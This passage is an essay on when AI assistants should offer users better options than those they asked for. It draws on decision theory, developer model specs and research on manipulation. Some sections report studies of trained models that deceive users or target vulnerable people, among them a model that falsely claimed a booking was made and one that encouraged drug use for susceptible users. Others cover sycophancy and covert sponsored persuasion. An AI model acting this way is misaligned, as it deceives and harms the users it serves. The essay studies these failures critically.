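*Living up to Expectations* (Joshi, Webber and Weischedel, 1984) argues that a system can answer a question truthfully and still mislead. People expect an expert to warn them when there is a better way to reach their goal. If an expert gives the administrator only a formula, she may reasonably conclude that nothing simpler exists. Joshi and colleagues held that a system with reason to expect such a false conclusion must change its answer or add to it. On their view, a system that doesn't mention the export does more harm than the loss of 90 hours, because it also helps to confirm her false belief that there is no easier way.

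By the end of the 1990s, researchers were working on mixed-initiative systems, in which the person and the program can each take the lead. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft proposed in 1999 that a program should compare the expected value of acting, asking and waiting. This produces two thresholds. Imagine a program that reads an email and guesses that the user wants a meeting in her calendar. Adding the meeting saves her ten minutes if the guess is right and costs her ten if it is wrong. Asking her first takes one minute and prevents the mistake. With a chance *p* that the guess is right, the average results in minutes are:

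- waiting: 0
- asking: 10*p* − 1
- acting: 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*)

Asking is better than waiting once *p* passes 0.1, and acting is better than asking once *p* passes 0.9. If she is on the phone and a question takes her three minutes, the program should ask only when *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7. If a question takes her one minute and she can undo a wrong entry in two, acting is better than asking once *p* reaches 0.5. The program should therefore account for how busy she is and how easily she can reverse its mistakes, as well as how likely its guess is to be right.

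The user of Horvitz's program already knows what a calendar entry is, so the program only needs a yes or no. The administrator can't decide about an export until someone describes it.

### When obedience is better

A robot that always obeys can do no better than the orders it receives. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares such a robot with one that treats orders as evidence of what a person values and then does whatever it thinks she would value most. In the model, the value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the person knows the weights. She gives good orders more often than bad ones, but doesn't always give the best one.

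They define the robot's autonomy advantage as the average value of its own action minus that of the action she ordered:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\,[\,R(\text{robot's action})-R(\text{ordered action})\,]$$

They prove that Δ is never negative for a robot that reasons perfectly from a correct model, and that such a robot should obey every order only if the person's orders are always the best ones. The robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying. The worse her orders are, the more it eventually gains, but it learns more slowly because her orders reveal less about what she values.

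In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot whose model left out features that the person cared about could do worse than one that simply obeyed. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features still did better than the obedient one, and it disobeyed less than a robot whose model had exactly the right features. For example, an assistant whose model included Joan's typing time but not double bookings would count her two hours on Monday as wasted and might take over the typing.

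Milli and colleagues suggest a way to notice such gaps. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether it would have followed each order if that order were its only evidence. Some set of values can usually explain a single order, so if many orders make no sense under any values its model allows, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. In their simulations, a trial of ten orders improved the results of robots whose models lacked features and did not worsen the results of the others. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but err towards obedience in the meantime.

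Their model doesn't fit the administrator. In the model, a person can order any of the available actions and sometimes picks a worse one by chance, but the administrator can't order an export she has never heard of. A robot using this model would treat each Monday's request for a formula as more evidence that she didn't want the export. An assistant has to read her request as a choice from *A*, the options she knows, and not from the larger set *B*. Milli and colleagues accept that people's mistakes aren't just random noise, and mention work on people with false beliefs as a step towards better models.

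Mentioning the export also avoids much of this dilemma. The assistant writes the formula she asked for, then tells her about another option she can request next time.

### How well the assistant understands

A *p* of 0.3 might rest on data from thousands of similar clinics or on a guess. Kaur and colleagues argue in their position paper on proactive assistants that how strongly an agent intervenes should depend on what it can legitimately claim to understand. They call this strength "commitment", and an intervention has more of it when it has greater consequences, is harder to reverse or closes off more options. Commitment differs from autonomy. An assistant that mentions the export unprompted and one that runs it unprompted both act autonomously, but running it commits the administrator to much more.

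Applied to the clinic, their two dimensions give four cases:

| | Low commitment | High commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Good understanding | Mention the export | Run the export |
| Poor understanding | Ask where the list comes from | Switch the export on without knowing why the manager switched it off |

Only the last is what Kaur and colleagues call epistemic overreach. They trace many failures of AI agents to it, including cases where an agent invents a fact and then acts on it.

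They take their limits on initiative from research on employees, which pictures a job as an inverted doughnut. At the centre are the job's prescribed duties, where a worker shouldn't improvise. Around them is a zone where initiative is welcome because others can still correct a mistake. Beyond that zone, the worker is exceeding their authority, however good their intentions. The formula belongs in the centre, so the assistant should write one that works. Adding a sentence about the export falls in the zone around it, and changing the clinic's privacy settings falls beyond that zone.

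Employees learn from coworkers' reactions how far they can go, but Kaur and colleagues point out that agents mostly lack this feedback. They therefore set four minimum requirements. The less an agent understands, the easier its actions should be to reverse. It should keep signs of doubt or disagreement visible, and it should be able to stop when those signs accumulate. Its uncertainty should also change what it does, so adding a disclaimer to a finished action isn't enough.

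These requirements are sensible but hard to apply without a way to measure understanding, and Kaur and colleagues leave open how to do that. An assistant that misunderstands the clinic may also misjudge how well it understands it. This is less of a problem when the assistant mentions an alternative than when it acts on one, because the administrator will check the suggestion against things the assistant doesn't know.

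An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, argue that a home assistant's prediction of what its user would like can call for different behaviour depending on the evidence for it. If the assistant has often seen her choose a certain lighting in the same situation, it might adjust the lights without asking. If it is relying on what other people like, it should suggest the change or ask. If it has watched her long enough to know that her choices vary, more questions won't help. It could then pick whichever option is easiest to reverse, or rotate among those she accepts.

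In the administrator's case, a question can reduce most of the uncertainty. A perfect answer about whether the export would suit her would spare her the false lead in 70% of cases, saving 42 minutes on average. No single question will settle everything, since she may not know whether her system has an export or whether the manager allows it. But the assistant can make the suggestion conditional, proposing that she look for an export command if the list comes from a booking system. A user who copies from a paper diary can dismiss that in seconds, so *L* is close to zero for her.

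An and colleagues also propose that an assistant should explain its suggestions, for instance by saying that one is based mostly on what other users do. That would help the administrator judge how much weight to give the suggestion. Their paper proposes a research programme and reports no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether such explanations would lead users to better decisions.

### Bad estimates

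An assistant may estimate *p* badly. For the administrator, this hardly matters. If the true chance were 3% instead of 30%, mentioning the export would still save her about 1.7 hours on average. In close cases, a bad estimate can lead to the wrong decision. An assistant that put the chance of improving the email at 60% would suggest the change, but if the true chance were 20%, the suggestion would waste 39 seconds of the writer's time on average. One such loss is trivial, but an assistant that is overconfident about small improvements will repeat the mistake throughout the day.

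A more serious weakness is that almost any suggestion can pass if *G* is large enough. Suppose the assistant thinks a new booking system has a 1 in 200 chance of saving the clinic 1,000 hours, and that finding out would take the administrator an hour. The average gain, after subtracting that hour, is about four hours, so the suggestion passes. A dozen others like it might pass too, and each would make the export harder to find. Estimates of huge, unlikely gains are also the hardest to check, and an assistant that searches widely for the highest score will tend to pick options whose gains it has overestimated. It would do better to rank its suggestions, treat very large estimated gains with suspicion and offer only the best one.

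### Small costs over many conversations

The fifteen seconds it takes to read a suggestion add up. Someone who gets 20 suggestions a day spends five minutes a day reading them, which comes to almost 19 hours over 225 working days. One suggestion like the export would easily save more time than that, but 20 a day about adjectives would not.

Poor suggestions also teach people to ignore suggestions. If each poor one makes the administrator one percentage point less likely to read the next good one, and the good one is worth 26 hours, she loses about 16 minutes on average, on top of the 15 seconds. Applying the rule to one reply at a time leaves out this loss. *c* should include the attention that a suggestion takes from later ones, and it should rise each time she ignores one.

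An and colleagues suggest letting users set an asking budget, which limits how often the assistant may question them. A similar budget for suggestions would raise the bar above zero. If the assistant can make only one suggestion a week, it should make one today only if it expects no better one to come up that week. But with a fixed budget, the assistant might already have used its suggestion on adjectives when the administrator mentions her retyping.

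### When nobody is watching

Now suppose the administrator has an agent with access to the booking system and asks it to copy the appointments into her spreadsheet every Sunday night. While copying them, the agent finds the export command. She isn't there to read a suggestion or answer a question.

The sums come out differently. The agent does the copying, so she saves her two hours whichever method it uses. The export might spare her two hours a year of correcting copying errors. But the exported file might also contain patients' phone numbers and their reasons for visiting, which she would never have typed, and the agent would be saving it to a folder that the whole clinic can open. If dealing with that would cost 100 hours, the agent should use the export only if

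$$p>\frac{100}{100+2}\approx 0.98$$

Even this understates the risk, because staff hours are a poor measure of harm to patients. Deleting the file on Monday won't help if someone has already copied it. And if nobody checks the folder, the agent will repeat the mistake every week.

She can't protect herself with a list of forbidden actions either, because she can't forbid what she hasn't thought of. Auster and Pavoni make the same point about a client who lists only what is off limits. The expert is then free to do anything the client doesn't know about, and has no reason to mention it. Listing what the agent may do is safer, but the export won't be on that list until someone tells her it exists. The agent can copy the appointments as she asked, check whether the export is switched on but not run it, and leave her a note about it for Monday morning.

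## What developers tell their assistants to do

Whether an agent leaves the administrator a note about the export depends partly on how its developer trained it. Some developers publish documents describing the behaviour they want. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, OpenAI has a Model Spec for the models behind ChatGPT, and Microsoft released a draft code of conduct in September 2026. Much of this material concerns safety and human oversight, but the documents are also relevant to when a model should do more than it was asked.

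The three documents don't influence today's assistants equally. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) directly in training and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave, although some of its specialised models don't fully fit the text. OpenAI reorganised its Spec on 29 October 2026 and admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training at the time of publication, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), and intends a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

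### Going beyond the words of a request

OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The company now bases the Spec on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness, the foundation, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. OpenAI treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what matters to someone, but the administrator's request is a clear signal only about the options she knew.

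Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the value of human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Telling her about the export does that. Running the export without asking might save her more time, but she would not have chosen it and might not understand where the new list came from.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI describes two ways a model can go wrong. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in situations its users didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own. OpenAI says GPT should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. GPT can then raise these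 points, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made.

One of OpenAI's examples is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. That user could probably foresee the regret by waiting ten minutes. The administrator needs information, because she wouldn't come up with the export however long she thought about her Monday. By Mowshowitz's account, the Spec covers her too, because GPT should check with the user when there is a new opportunity she might want.

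Anthropic asks Claude to attend to a person's immediate wishes, the deeper goals behind them and the person's unstated standards. The administrator's immediate wish is for a formula, and her deeper goal is to get a clean list with less work. An unstated standard might be that the formula must not change double-barrelled surnames, which she would mention only after it had changed one. Anthropic also asks Claude to respect people's autonomy and to volunteer information they would want.

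Whether Claude should mention the export depends on whether the user would want to know about it. Maya hates repetitive work and would want to know, but Joan retypes her list to catch double bookings and might not. Both could send Claude the same message, so Claude has to guess. If it wrongly guesses that Joan would want to know, she only has to read one extra sentence.

Mowshowitz sees a broader difference between the two companies' documents. The Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue, and the October revision may have widened the gap. This probably matters little for the administrator, since a rule about supporting choice and a habit of considerate help both favour telling her. It would matter more when the rules don't settle a case. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Spec's new examples several reasons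 all support the same answer, so the examples don't teach the model what to do when reasons conflict. An assistant could learn from them to mention a free export that saves 90 hours a year without learning whether to mention one that saves ten minutes.

### Control before completion

Microsoft's draft code of conduct mainly aims to keep people in meaningful control as AI becomes more powerful, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. It applies to the models Microsoft builds in-house (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). THE Journal reports that the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing the task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

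An agent with access to the booking system may have to choose between control and completion, which an assistant that only writes replies will rarely have to do. Suppose the administrator tells the agent to get the list into her spreadsheet by nine, and it finds that her manager has disabled the export. It may be able to switch the export back on or run it from another account. Microsoft's priority rules out both, even if the agent then misses the deadline. OpenAI's Spec has a similar effect. Mowshowitz reports that it has a new note that GPT should not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly, so the agent couldn't ask a second agent to run the export either.

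An agent that puts control first must still decide whether to mention what it found. It could report that the export exists and that someone has disabled it, so that the administrator could ask her manager why. That seems to fit the draft's purpose, since people can't control what they don't know about. But this is an inference from a principle about controlling AI, and reading that principle as a general duty to tell people about better options would go too far.

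Developers can also limit what an assistant suggests. Newsroom America explains that OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers who build products on its models direct those products within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. If a software company put GPT inside a spreadsheet program and told it to return only formulas, the administrator would probably get only a formula. She would have no way of telling whether the company had a good reason, such as keeping stray text out of cells, or preferred that users not hear about other companies' products.

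In an explanation that predates the October revision, OpenAI defended this hierarchy on the grounds of human autonomy. It argued that training models to choose which instructions to obey, based on the company's own view of what is good for society, would make OpenAI a judge of morality on a very broad scale. This is a good argument against a model refusing an instruction because it disapproves, but a weaker one against a model following the instruction and adding a fact, because the user can still do as she likes.

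### A draft for important decisions

The most detailed guidance on widening a person's options comes from outside the AI companies. Forethought, a research organisation concerned with how society handles rapid AI progress, published *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), which proposes text that a developer could add to a constitution or Model Spec. A Forethought researcher spent a couple of days on the note and calls its conclusions "very tentative".

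The proposed text has the assistant advise the user, who makes the decision. People often present a decision as a choice between two options when there are more, so the assistant should help them see other options, including intermediate ones, and ways to get more information or help. If a decision is unusually consequential, the assistant can also ask whether the person should make it quickly, alone, or with only the information they have.

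In one of the note's scenarios, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after the safety team finds worrying but inconclusive behaviour in a new model. Two competitors are rumoured to be close behind. The researcher's ideal reply adds several options to pausing and continuing:

- publish the findings even if the company doesn't pause
- ask the competitors directly whether they would pause too
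- bring the concern to the government
- pause for 90 days, with criteria for starting again

It also points out that the executive's belief in the company's superior safety culture is self-serving and hard to verify, and asks under what conditions the executive would pause. The draft recommends presenting such biases as ones anyone in the same position might have.

Under the draft, an assistant can also raise an important consideration that the user didn't ask about, but it should do so openly, with a phrase such as "One thing that I'll flag separately", and not present it as an answer to the question. In the example given, a senator's aide asks which health bills could pass and would appeal to voters. Ideally, the assistant recommends bills on those terms, then separately mentions a pandemic preparedness bill that isn't a political winner but could matter enormously. It acknowledges that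 this may not change the senator's priorities and returns to the original question.

Forethought's researcher worries that all this could be annoying. If the user has asked a clear question and given enough context, the assistant should answer it. It should hold back a new framing that it expects to frustrate the user. The bar for raising something depends on the stakes and on how receptive the user is likely to be, which resemble the gain *G* and the chance *q* of a follow-up in the threshold rule. The draft also suggests considering whether the user would thank the assistant for the reframing, "either now or in hindsight".

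The researcher compared the ideal replies with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini. The assistants tended to launch into detailed analysis and seldom questioned the framing or how the person was making the decision. The researcher rated their answers to the pause question "fairly bad". They did better on other questions. A couple mentioned the pandemic bill, though only in passing, and their career advice to a restless product manager was acceptable.

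This is weak evidence about assistants in general. It comes from only four scenarios, two of them about executives at AI companies, and the person who wrote the ideal replies also judged the other replies against them. The note includes no scores and no ratings from people who might ask such questions. A busy executive might have preferred the detailed analysis to a reply that questioned the decision process and then asked how they were feeling. The researcher also didn't report trying the draft text on a model, so it isn't clear whether the text would produce better advice. Developers have released several stronger models since April 2026.

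### The same request under each document

The principles lead to much the same reply to the administrator's original message. Her question is clear, so the assistant should write the formula, then mention that many booking systems can export such a list and leave the choice to her. OpenAI's warning against privately deciding what someone wants and Anthropic's respect for autonomy both count against giving her the export instead of the formula. Forethought wrote its draft for weightier decisions, but its advice to answer first and flag the other matter separately fits her request well.

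The documents leave it more to the model's judgement whether to ask a question first. Asking the user where her list came from might lead to a better suggestion, but she would have to wait for the formula. Forethought's draft favours clarifying questions when the assistant needs them to give good advice, and a direct answer when it doesn't. The assistant can write this formula without knowing about the booking system, so it can ask its question at the end of the reply.

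### "Just the formula"

Suppose the administrator had written "Just the formula, please, nothing else." She hasn't turned down the export, because she hasn't heard of it. She may only want to skip an explanation of how the formula works. She may plan to paste the whole reply into a cell, where an extra sentence would cause an error. Or she may be fed up with assistants that always suggest something.

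OpenAI lets users explicitly override many of the Spec's defaults, and Newsroom America lists support for human agency among the defaults it added in October. On that reading, GPT should follow her instruction and send the formula alone. But OpenAI also warns against following instructions only literally in situations the user didn't anticipate, and she didn't anticipate this one. Anthropic's principles conflict in a similar way, because she would probably want to know about the export but has told Claude what she wants in the reply. Microsoft prioritises human control, which would favour sending the formula alone if it includes control over what an assistant puts in its answer.

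Forethought's two tests can also conflict. She might well find the extra sentence irritating at ten to nine on Monday, which is a reason to leave it out, but be grateful for it by the end of the month, which is a reason to include it. Under the draft, the assistant has more reason to speak up as the stakes rise, but 90 hours of typing a year falls somewhere between a trivial matter and the momentous decisions the researcher had in mind. The researcher also wanted to check that the behaviour was mostly limited to important decisions and didn't make assistants less helpful elsewhere.

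If the sentence only took her a minute to read, the threshold rule would easily justify it. But adding it also ignores a plain instruction, so she may stop trusting the assistant to do as she asks. The case for adding it is strongest in a chat where she is clearly going to read the reply herself and "nothing else" could easily mean "no explanation". If her words also rule out suggestions, or if the reply goes straight into a spreadsheet, the assistant should send only the formula and wait for a better moment, such as her next question about the list.

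Her instruction means more if she gives it after hearing about the export. She has then compared the two options and may have reasons that the assistant can't see, so it should write the formula without mentioning the export again. One of Forethought's scenarios suggests an exception. An executive at OpenAI asks how to divide computing power among several teams, and the ideal reply questions whether a meeting full of lobbying is the right way to decide. The executive says there is no time for a long process, so the assistant gives its advice but also suggests telling the meeting that the process needs another look. When the executive later dismisses the safety team's concerns as science fiction, the assistant disagrees once, briefly, and then helps explain the small allocation the executive wants. Similarly, if the administrator later mentioned that a typing error had sent a patient to the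 wrong appointment, the assistant would have a new reason to mention the export.

Many assistants now remember earlier conversations, so a request for "just the formula" can affect later ones. Mowshowitz reports that the new Spec tells GPT to use a person's history without overgeneralising from it. If an assistant stored that she wants only formulas, it might leave out the export every Monday for years, when she had only meant that she was running late.

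## How showing an alternative can steer the user

An assistant that has decided to mention the export still has to choose whether to put it before or after the formula, on its own or in a list, and with or without a warning about the clinic's settings. Placement and wording would hardly matter if the administrator already had a firm preference. But people form many preferences while they are choosing, so no version is neutral, and each may leave her wanting something slightly different. Leaving the export out isn't neutral either, because it limits her to the options she already knew.

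### Tilting a choice without lying

Suppose the assistant lists the formula, the export and a third method, which is to save the list as a PDF and convert that into a spreadsheet. The PDF method takes longer to learn than the export and saves less time, so nobody who knows about the export should want it. It still saves more time than the formula. Researchers call such an option an asymmetrically dominated decoy, because only one of the other options beats it in every respect. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) showed that a decoy can draw people towards the option that beats it, here the export. This breaks regularity, the rule that adding an option can't make an existing one more popular.

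*Deviations of rational choice* describes a later experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which people chose between six dollars and a nice pen, and 36% took the pen. A second group could also choose a plain pen. Only 2% did, but 46% took the nice one.

Other results are weaker. The 38 people in *Attraction to similar options* picked the option the decoy favoured 52% of the time, when 50% would have meant no effect. Only seven differed significantly from 50% individually, and two of those seven picked the favoured option less than half the time. Decoys also tend to fail when people can see or taste the options instead of comparing numbers. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* reports that the effect is larger when the manipulated feature better predicts the outcome people want, which suggests that people treat a decoy partly as a clue. If so, decoys might work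 best when they come from an assistant whose past lists have been informative.

The order of a list can also steer the user. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had frequent e-book readers choose a book with help from a chatbot, and secretly treated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% of readers chose a sponsored one, compared with the 20% expected by chance. An effect of that size could decide the choice for Ruth, the receptionist with the ten-minute list, because her two options are almost equally good, but it wouldn't stop the administrator from noticing that the export saves her 90 hours a year.

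A default is what happens if a person does nothing. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) gives the example of organ donation, where the default greatly affects how many people register, because of inertia and the effort of changing it. More people become donors when the form counts them in unless they object. An assistant with access to the booking system could create a default by saying it will use the export from next Monday unless the administrator tells it not to. She might be too busy to reply, and the assistant could then mistake her silence for a preference.

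The first answer she receives can become an anchor. Jo and colleagues expect this to be worst when people have weak opinions and would gain most from exploring. If the assistant starts with the formula, the administrator may judge the export by how well it tidies text, while if it starts with the export, the formula may look like a partial fix. Numbers can anchor her too, as they did the students Ariely and colleagues asked to price a keyboard. If the assistant mentions that some clinics spend an afternoon on the setup, ten minutes will sound quick. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) found that classical biases reappeared when people made choices through a conversational agent, so there is little reason to expect chat to remove these effects.

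People can have too many options, so a longer list may not be fairer, even though it leaves more to the user. A 2015 meta-analysis by Chernev and colleagues linked choice overload to complex sets of options, difficult decisions and uncertainty about one's own preferences. Jo and colleagues cite it to explain why people who could ask an assistant for almost anything fall back on familiar requests. If the administrator were given ten ways to produce her list at ten to nine on a Monday, she might just copy the formula. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a test of an early warning system for chatbots with 12 people. One panel listed every manipulative tactic the chatbot had used. People found the amount of information overwhelming and rarely used the panel, so the researchers replaced it with a short summary.

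### When influence becomes manipulation

If every presentation has some influence, influence alone can't be the objection. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. On this view, a persuader gives reasons that the other person can weigh, and a coercer removes every acceptable option but one. The other person knows what is happening in both cases, but a manipulated person doesn't.

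Manipulation in this sense needn't involve a lie or a bad result. Suppose a man wants to drink less, and his friends secretly arrange for him to keep seeing articles about the calories in alcohol. They have manipulated him even if every article is accurate and he is glad to be drinking less.

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on one definition. They identify four features that definitions draw on, and these can come apart:

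| Feature | What it means | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people raises the system's reward in training | Raters prefer answers that make the user feel clever for asking |
| Intent | The system plans how its influence will serve some objective | The assistant adds the PDF route in order to sell the export |
| Covertness | The person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them | She takes the PDF route for a serious suggestion |
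| Harm | The person ends up worse off than they would have been otherwise | She buys a program she doesn't need |

Incentives, intent, covertness and harm are all hard to measure. A system may never act on an incentive, and it can influence someone by accident. To detect intent, a researcher could check whether the system changes its behavior when that behavior starts to influence people differently. Asking people whether they noticed any influence may prompt them to say yes. Judging harm requires estimating what would have happened without the system, which is hard because people change anyway, often for the better.

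Some philosophers deny that manipulation must be hidden. One account defines it as careless influence, which can happen in the open. This definition suits AI systems because it doesn't require a plan to manipulate. A developer who rewards an assistant for whatever wording persuades people, without checking whether it gives them good reasons, would be careless in this sense even if everyone could see the wording. For assistants, it therefore seems best to define manipulation as influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning, often covertly.

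The assistant could follow the formula with any of these sentences:

- "Many booking systems can export this list as a spreadsheet." This is plain disclosure. It adds the export to the options she can think of and goes no further.
- "An export would save you the typing, but check that your clinic allows it." This is persuasion, because it gives her a reason and a reservation that she can test against what she knows.
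- "Most well-run clinics gave up retyping years ago." If the assistant has no evidence for this and adds it to embarrass her, this is manipulation.

Even plainly telling the user about an alternative will tilt her choice a little, because the sentence has to go somewhere and its position affects her. Choosing that position because it will sway her without her noticing is manipulation. The PDF route is harder to judge, because an assistant that was only trying to be thorough could give the same list. The list would sway her equally in both cases, but only an assistant that wrote it for that purpose would be exploiting a weakness in how she decides.

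### Steering that nobody intended

A developer can build an assistant that steers users without intending to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems whose actions can change the preferences by which people judge them. In its simplest example, a man called Bob has two possible states of mind. In his natural state, he dislikes conspiracy theories and scores each one the system shows him at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. If the system does nothing, he stays in or returns to his natural state, and the score is 0.

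Whether the system should convert Bob depends on which Bob does the scoring. Over three steps, the totals are:

| Whose preferences count | Show a theory every time | Never show one |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | 0 |

If Bob's preferences at each moment count, the total over *H* steps is

$$-100+100(H-1)=100(H-2)$$

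so converting him pays as soon as there are more than two steps. Nobody has to tell the system to do it. If only his final preferences count, converting him pays even when there is a single step, because the new Bob approves of what happened to the old one.

Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF resembles the last row of the table. People judge an answer after reading it, so it can win them over and score well by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out information. A hindsight judgement has the same weakness, because the user gives it after the assistant has had more time to change what she wants. The risk is small with the export, since the administrator can count the hours she saves, but larger with career advice, where the assistant could change the user's idea of a good career.

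Relying on a person's original preferences causes other problems. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there. Such a system can also lock in a mistake. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it will work to keep him one.

The paper compares eight such objectives and finds faults in all of them. The most cautious one allows a course of action only if the person would not consider it worse than doing nothing under any preferences they might come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this test. The mathematics also doesn't show which changes are good, because the same numbers could describe a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them, and many people would approve of that influence.

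*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which training produced unintended steering. The researchers trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed, and they disliked hearing about the failure. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped, but the model learned to nudge users away from booking. In another task, users asked a chatbot for support with problems such as drug use. Only 2% would reward it for encouraging the harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for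 sycophancy mostly missed the change.

Training a model to please some users can also change how it treats everyone else if it can't tell who wants what. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a small model to please simulated users and varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Before this training, the model sided with 34% of the posters whom readers had blamed. That figure rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers among the training users, and didn't rise when there were none. The model still distinguished people who were at fault from people who weren't as well as before, but it was more likely to side with both.

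Asking for honesty made little difference. The increase was 11 points among blamed posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and 13 among those who didn't ask. When users stated their goals during training, the model instead mostly targeted those seeking validation, much like the models that Williams and colleagues trained. The experiment suggests that adding "tell me if there's a better way" to the administrator's request may not undo what the assistant learned from other people's approval. But it concerned personal quarrels, so it doesn't establish that an assistant trained this way would reassure her about her retyping.

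### When someone pays for the suggestion

A developer may also want its assistant to steer users. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google extended advertising to the AI summaries in its desktop search in May 2025, and that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks, the ChatGPT pilot had reportedly reached about $100 million in annualized revenue.

A conventional advertisement sits apart from the search results, so people can learn to skip it, but a chatbot can work the promotion into its advice. Salvi and colleagues tested this on 2,012 people, using an ordinary search page and chatbots built on five leading models. They also asked participants if they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had promoted. The accuracy figures below score anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

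| How people found their book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

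Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference until the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people. When it was trying to persuade, the labels and the warning had no statistically significant effect on what people chose.

The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but readers were most likely to choose one when the chatbot raised doubts about the other books or described them briefly and flatly. This is a correlation, since the chatbots chose their own tactics, but the same thing could happen at the clinic. An assistant whose developer sold the nightly copying program could describe the program warmly and then add that an export "may work, depending on your system". Every word would be true, but she would probably not look for the export.

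People were also content with the books they had been steered towards. Salvi and colleagues let them swap their book for a dollar, and those who had used a persuasive chatbot kept it about as often as the others. The share who kept it fell by about five percentage points after they learned which books were sponsored. A user's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that nobody steered her. But the researchers sponsored books at random, so many readers may have lost very little. The study also involved cheap books, a single session and chatbots explicitly told to persuade, so it doesn't measure the effect of current advertisements in ChatGPT.

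An AI assistant can promote a product through the question it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulated 40 shopping decisions in which an AI agent asked a question before choosing. After a neutral question, the agent chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases. After a question targeted to favour that product, it chose it in 70%. The targeted question made the choice worse in 12 cases and better in none. No human shoppers took part, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people. But the result is a reason for caution about the clarifying questions that otherwise seem useful to the administrator. If the assistant asks whether she would like the whole job to run overnight, the question leads to the paid program, whereas asking where her list comes from leads to whatever suits her booking system.

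Users can resist this steering to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* found that a short prompt asking for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in all twelve models it tested. A table makes it harder for an assistant to describe one product in a paragraph and another in a single line. But the administrator would have to suspect that something was missing before she thought to ask for one.

### Putting a budget on influence

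Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change what people want, and propose to govern that change. Their approach, Constructive Alignment, has the system aim at a person's well-being over time, within limits. The system should avoid setting her urges against her long-term values, and she should still endorse the result later. It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. It may also shift her preferences only up to a set limit.

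The budget compares two futures, one with the assistant and one with a baseline, such as minimal intervention. Let *Δ<sub>t</sub>* be the distance at time *t* between the preferences that she would be expected to have in each. The limits are

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_t\le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_t\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for every } t$$

where *B* is the total budget and *δ*<sub>max</sub> is the largest gap allowed at any one time. For example, suppose the administrator's liking for automation would stay at 4 out of 10 without the assistant, but with it rises to 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 over four weeks. The gaps are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which add up to 5. With a budget of 4, the assistant breaks the limit in the fourth week.

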